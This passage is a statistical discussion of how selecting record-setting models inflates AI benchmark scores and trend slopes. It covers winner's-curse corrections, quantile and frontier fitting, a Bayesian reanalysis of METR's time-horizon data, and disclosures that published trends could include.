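Møllersen and Holsbø estimated what the best true score must have been to produce the top score on a leaderboard. They treated the measured scores as true scores, cut off those above a trial value, and simulated the competition many times. They then adjusted the cutoff until the average winning score in the simulations equalled the real winning score. The final cutoff was their estimate.

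This method gave about 90.6% for the obesity competition. In a more cautious version, they chose the cutoff so that the real winner's score was at the upper end of the simulated 95% range. That cutoff was 90.26%, and 1,844 teams had scored higher on the leaderboard. They also tried shrinking the scores instead of cutting them off, with similar results.

The method requires every entrant's score, the size of the noise and the correlation between errors. It suits competitions with thousands of teams better than a frontier with three close rivals. If three equally able models are tested on SWE-bench Verified and the best scores 81%, that score is expected to be about 1.1 points too high, so the estimate is 79.9%. If the other two are much less able, the estimate is 81%. Three noisy scores are often not enough to tell which case applies.

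Xu and colleagues resample tasks to estimate how much noise inflates the top score. For SWE-bench Verified, they draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and rank the models on that sample. They then compare the top model's score on the sample with its score on the full test. After 5,000 draws, they average the differences and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier. This correction of 0.9 points lowers the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

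Each sample contains fewer tasks than the full test because some of the measured gaps between models are due to luck. With full-sized samples, those gaps would count as real differences, whereas smaller samples add enough noise to change the ranking of nearly tied models.

In the split-half test, the correction reduced the leader's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where Xu and colleagues knew the true scores, it reduced the leader's bias from 1.41 points to 0.21. They warn that the correction can be too small or too large when the true gaps between models are about the size of the noise. The correction also doesn't account for run noise, because it uses only the answers the models have already given.

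These corrections apply to a single leaderboard, but the same reasoning works for a slope. An analyst can simulate series of releases with different amounts of drift (the true slope) and find the drift that reproduces the slope of the observed records. In the earlier table for ten models, a drift of 0.5 makes the running maximum rise by 0.58 noise units per model, so an analyst who observes a slope of 0.58 would estimate the true slope at 0.5. An observed slope of 0.28 would suggest a drift of 0.1, but this is weak evidence of progress, since models that don't improve at all produce an average slope of 0.23.

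### Inference on winners

Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that makes no assumption about how true scores are distributed. It uses the fact that a record must have beaten the previous record. Let x be the new record, r the previous one and s the noise in the new score. The corrected score μ is the solution of

[1 − Φ((x − μ)/s)] / [1 − Φ((r − μ)/s)] = 1/2

The left side is the chance that a model with true score μ would score at least x, given that it beat r. Setting this to one half makes the estimate equally likely to be too high or too low.

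If the noise is normal and independent, the size of the correction depends only on the lead over the previous record. *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, a 2024 paper, proves the corresponding result for the lower confidence bound on a winner's true score. In standard deviations of the noise, the corrections are:

| Lead over the previous record | Amount to subtract |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
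| 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.25 | 2.57 |

On METR's old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, and the previous record was 173 minutes. With model-specific noise of 0.4 doublings, its lead is 1.9 standard deviations, and its corrected horizon is about 285 minutes. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes and Grok 4 had 109, a lead of only 0.16 standard deviations. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.1 is about 36 minutes, which is implausible because its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, had a horizon of 86 minutes.

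The correction is so large because if a model with a low true score set a record, it would probably do so narrowly. A narrow record is compatible with a wide range of true scores, so the confidence interval is wide. A regression through such estimates would have to give narrow records very little weight.

For most purposes, Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method, which limits how far the estimate can move. They compared the methods on the best-looking neighbourhoods in 50 areas of the United States, estimating how many percentiles higher in the income distribution children from these neighbourhoods would end up:

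| Method | Average estimate | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.3 percentiles | 1.1 |
| Hybrid | 10.3 percentiles | 3.6 |
| Full conditional correction | 8.2 percentiles | 21.5 |

The hybrid method guarantees that its intervals contain the true value at least at the stated rate, on average over all possible winners. The conditional method guarantees this for each winner separately, but a trend with many records needs only the average guarantee.

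The correction can be larger than it was in JOBSTART. In an earlier version of the paper, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) applied it to an experiment on charitable donations, and the corrected effect of the best treatment fell below the usual confidence interval.

*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to every position in a ranking, so an analyst could also correct the scores of models below the record. Some other methods for the top few positions require independent observations, according to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024). Scores of models that take the same test aren't independent.

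### Fitting all models at once

The remaining methods fit a curve to all the models, not just the record holders, and place it near the top of the scores instead of in the middle.

Quantile regression fits a curve that a chosen share of the scores should fall below. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used it on thousands of open-weight models to estimate the score that 98% of models should fall below at each level of training compute. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the models are above it. They chose a high quantile instead of the maximum because they found outliers in all model families.

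The curves were fitted to one period and tested on the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, new models scored above the curve more often, because scores at a given level of compute were rising.

Unlike the maximum, a quantile doesn't tend to rise just because more models come out. Noise still raises it a little. If the standard deviation is 5 points for true scores and 1.8 for noise, the 98% curve is about 0.6 points too high, whether there are 1,000 models or 10,000. The method also needs a lot of data. With METR's 33 models, fewer than one model on average would be above a 98% curve, so the curve would depend almost entirely on the highest scores.

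Stochastic frontier analysis comes from economics, where Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt described it in a 1977 article that *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an economic framework for evaluating language models, cites. Applied to benchmark scores, it would assume

measured score = frontier + noise − shortfall

The noise can be positive or negative, but the shortfall can't be negative, so scores spread further below the frontier than above it. The method uses this asymmetry to estimate the size of the noise and the shortfall separately. A model can then score above the frontier by luck without pulling the whole line up to its score. The asymmetry is hard to measure with few models. The method doesn't yet seem to be in use for AI benchmark trends.

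A frontier estimated without a noise term is sensitive to errors in a few observations. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares the prices and quality of 318 language models using data envelopment analysis, which has no noise term and draws the frontier through the most extreme observations. Only two models were on the frontier, both from the company Liquid and both priced at $0.01 per million tokens. Measured against that frontier, the typical model cost 11.5 times as much as it should. An error in those two data points would change the result for all the other models.

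An upper quantile or a fitted frontier also estimates a different quantity from the average, so its slope can differ from the average's without bias. Suppose the average true score rises from 50 to 55 in a year while the standard deviation across models grows from 5 to 8 points. The 98% quantile then rises by 11 points, more than twice as fast as the average, even without measurement noise. Someone who wants to know what the best systems can do should use the steeper line.

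### A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data

A hierarchical model estimates the scores and the trend together, so each AI model's estimate draws on the results of the others. METR instead fits a separate success curve to each AI model and then fits a line through the resulting time horizons. Its tests suggest that sharing information across models helps, because giving every curve the same steepness predicted results on held-out task families better than any alternative it tried. The shared steepness also lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8.

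*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* goes further by fitting a statistical model to METR's 2026 data. It uses a standard method from educational testing, which gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, much as the ECI does for benchmarks. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Ability follows a curve over release dates, and the paper estimates all of these quantities together.

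When ability is assumed to follow a straight line over time, the joint fit gives a horizon doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1). METR's two-step method gave 131 days, also 4.3 months (interval 3.5 to 5.3), for models since 2023 on the same suite. The joint fit therefore made almost no difference to the slope.

The assumed shape of the curve mattered much more. A straight line, two kinds of accelerating curve and a curve that levels off all fitted the data about equally well. The first three gave these average dates for two horizons:

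| Shape of the ability curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |

The curve that levels off almost never reached either horizon. Newer models have overtaken these forecasts, but the differences between them are still useful. Replacing the straight line with a quadratic curve moves the forecast date for the 125-year horizon by two and a half years. Leaving out METR's non-record models in 2025 makes the slope an estimated 2% too steep, which would move that date by about two months.

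This agreement with METR isn't strong evidence that record selection is harmless, because the joint model's data also come mostly from frontier models. A hierarchical model can correct for lucky scores only if the data also include the unlucky candidates.

The credible intervals are also too narrow, because the reanalysis treats the human times as exact. Its estimates of the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, are even more uncertain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gives 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty but 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task of that length, because some tasks are much harder than others.

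In a reply, a statistician who works with METR reported that his Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that the reanalysis had overestimated the variation in difficulty by combining measured human times with noisier expert estimates. Joint models can therefore agree on the doubling time but differ widely in their horizon estimates.

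### What a published trend should disclose

Most of these corrections need information that only the people who made the chart have. Four items would let readers estimate the bias themselves:

- The number of candidates, including models that the evaluator measured but left off the chart and, where known, private variants.
- The exact selection rule, and whether the analyst chose it before seeing the scores.
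- The number of runs per model, and whether the chart shows their average or the best one.
- The slope and level of the trend with and without the models that didn't set records.

The last item can be as short as a pair of doubling times, like the 147 and 150 days for METR's 2025 models.

It also helps to show how easily the record holders could change, as Xu and colleagues do by listing how often each model comes first when they resample the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders come first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed model 26.4%.

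*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method on a frontier of benchmark scores against energy use. It recomputes the frontier 2,000 times, each time resampling the test items and attempts and slightly changing the energy readings. Of the 21 models and settings on the frontier, 18 stay there in at least 85% of the draws, but one, GLM-4.5-Air without thinking, stays in only 49%.
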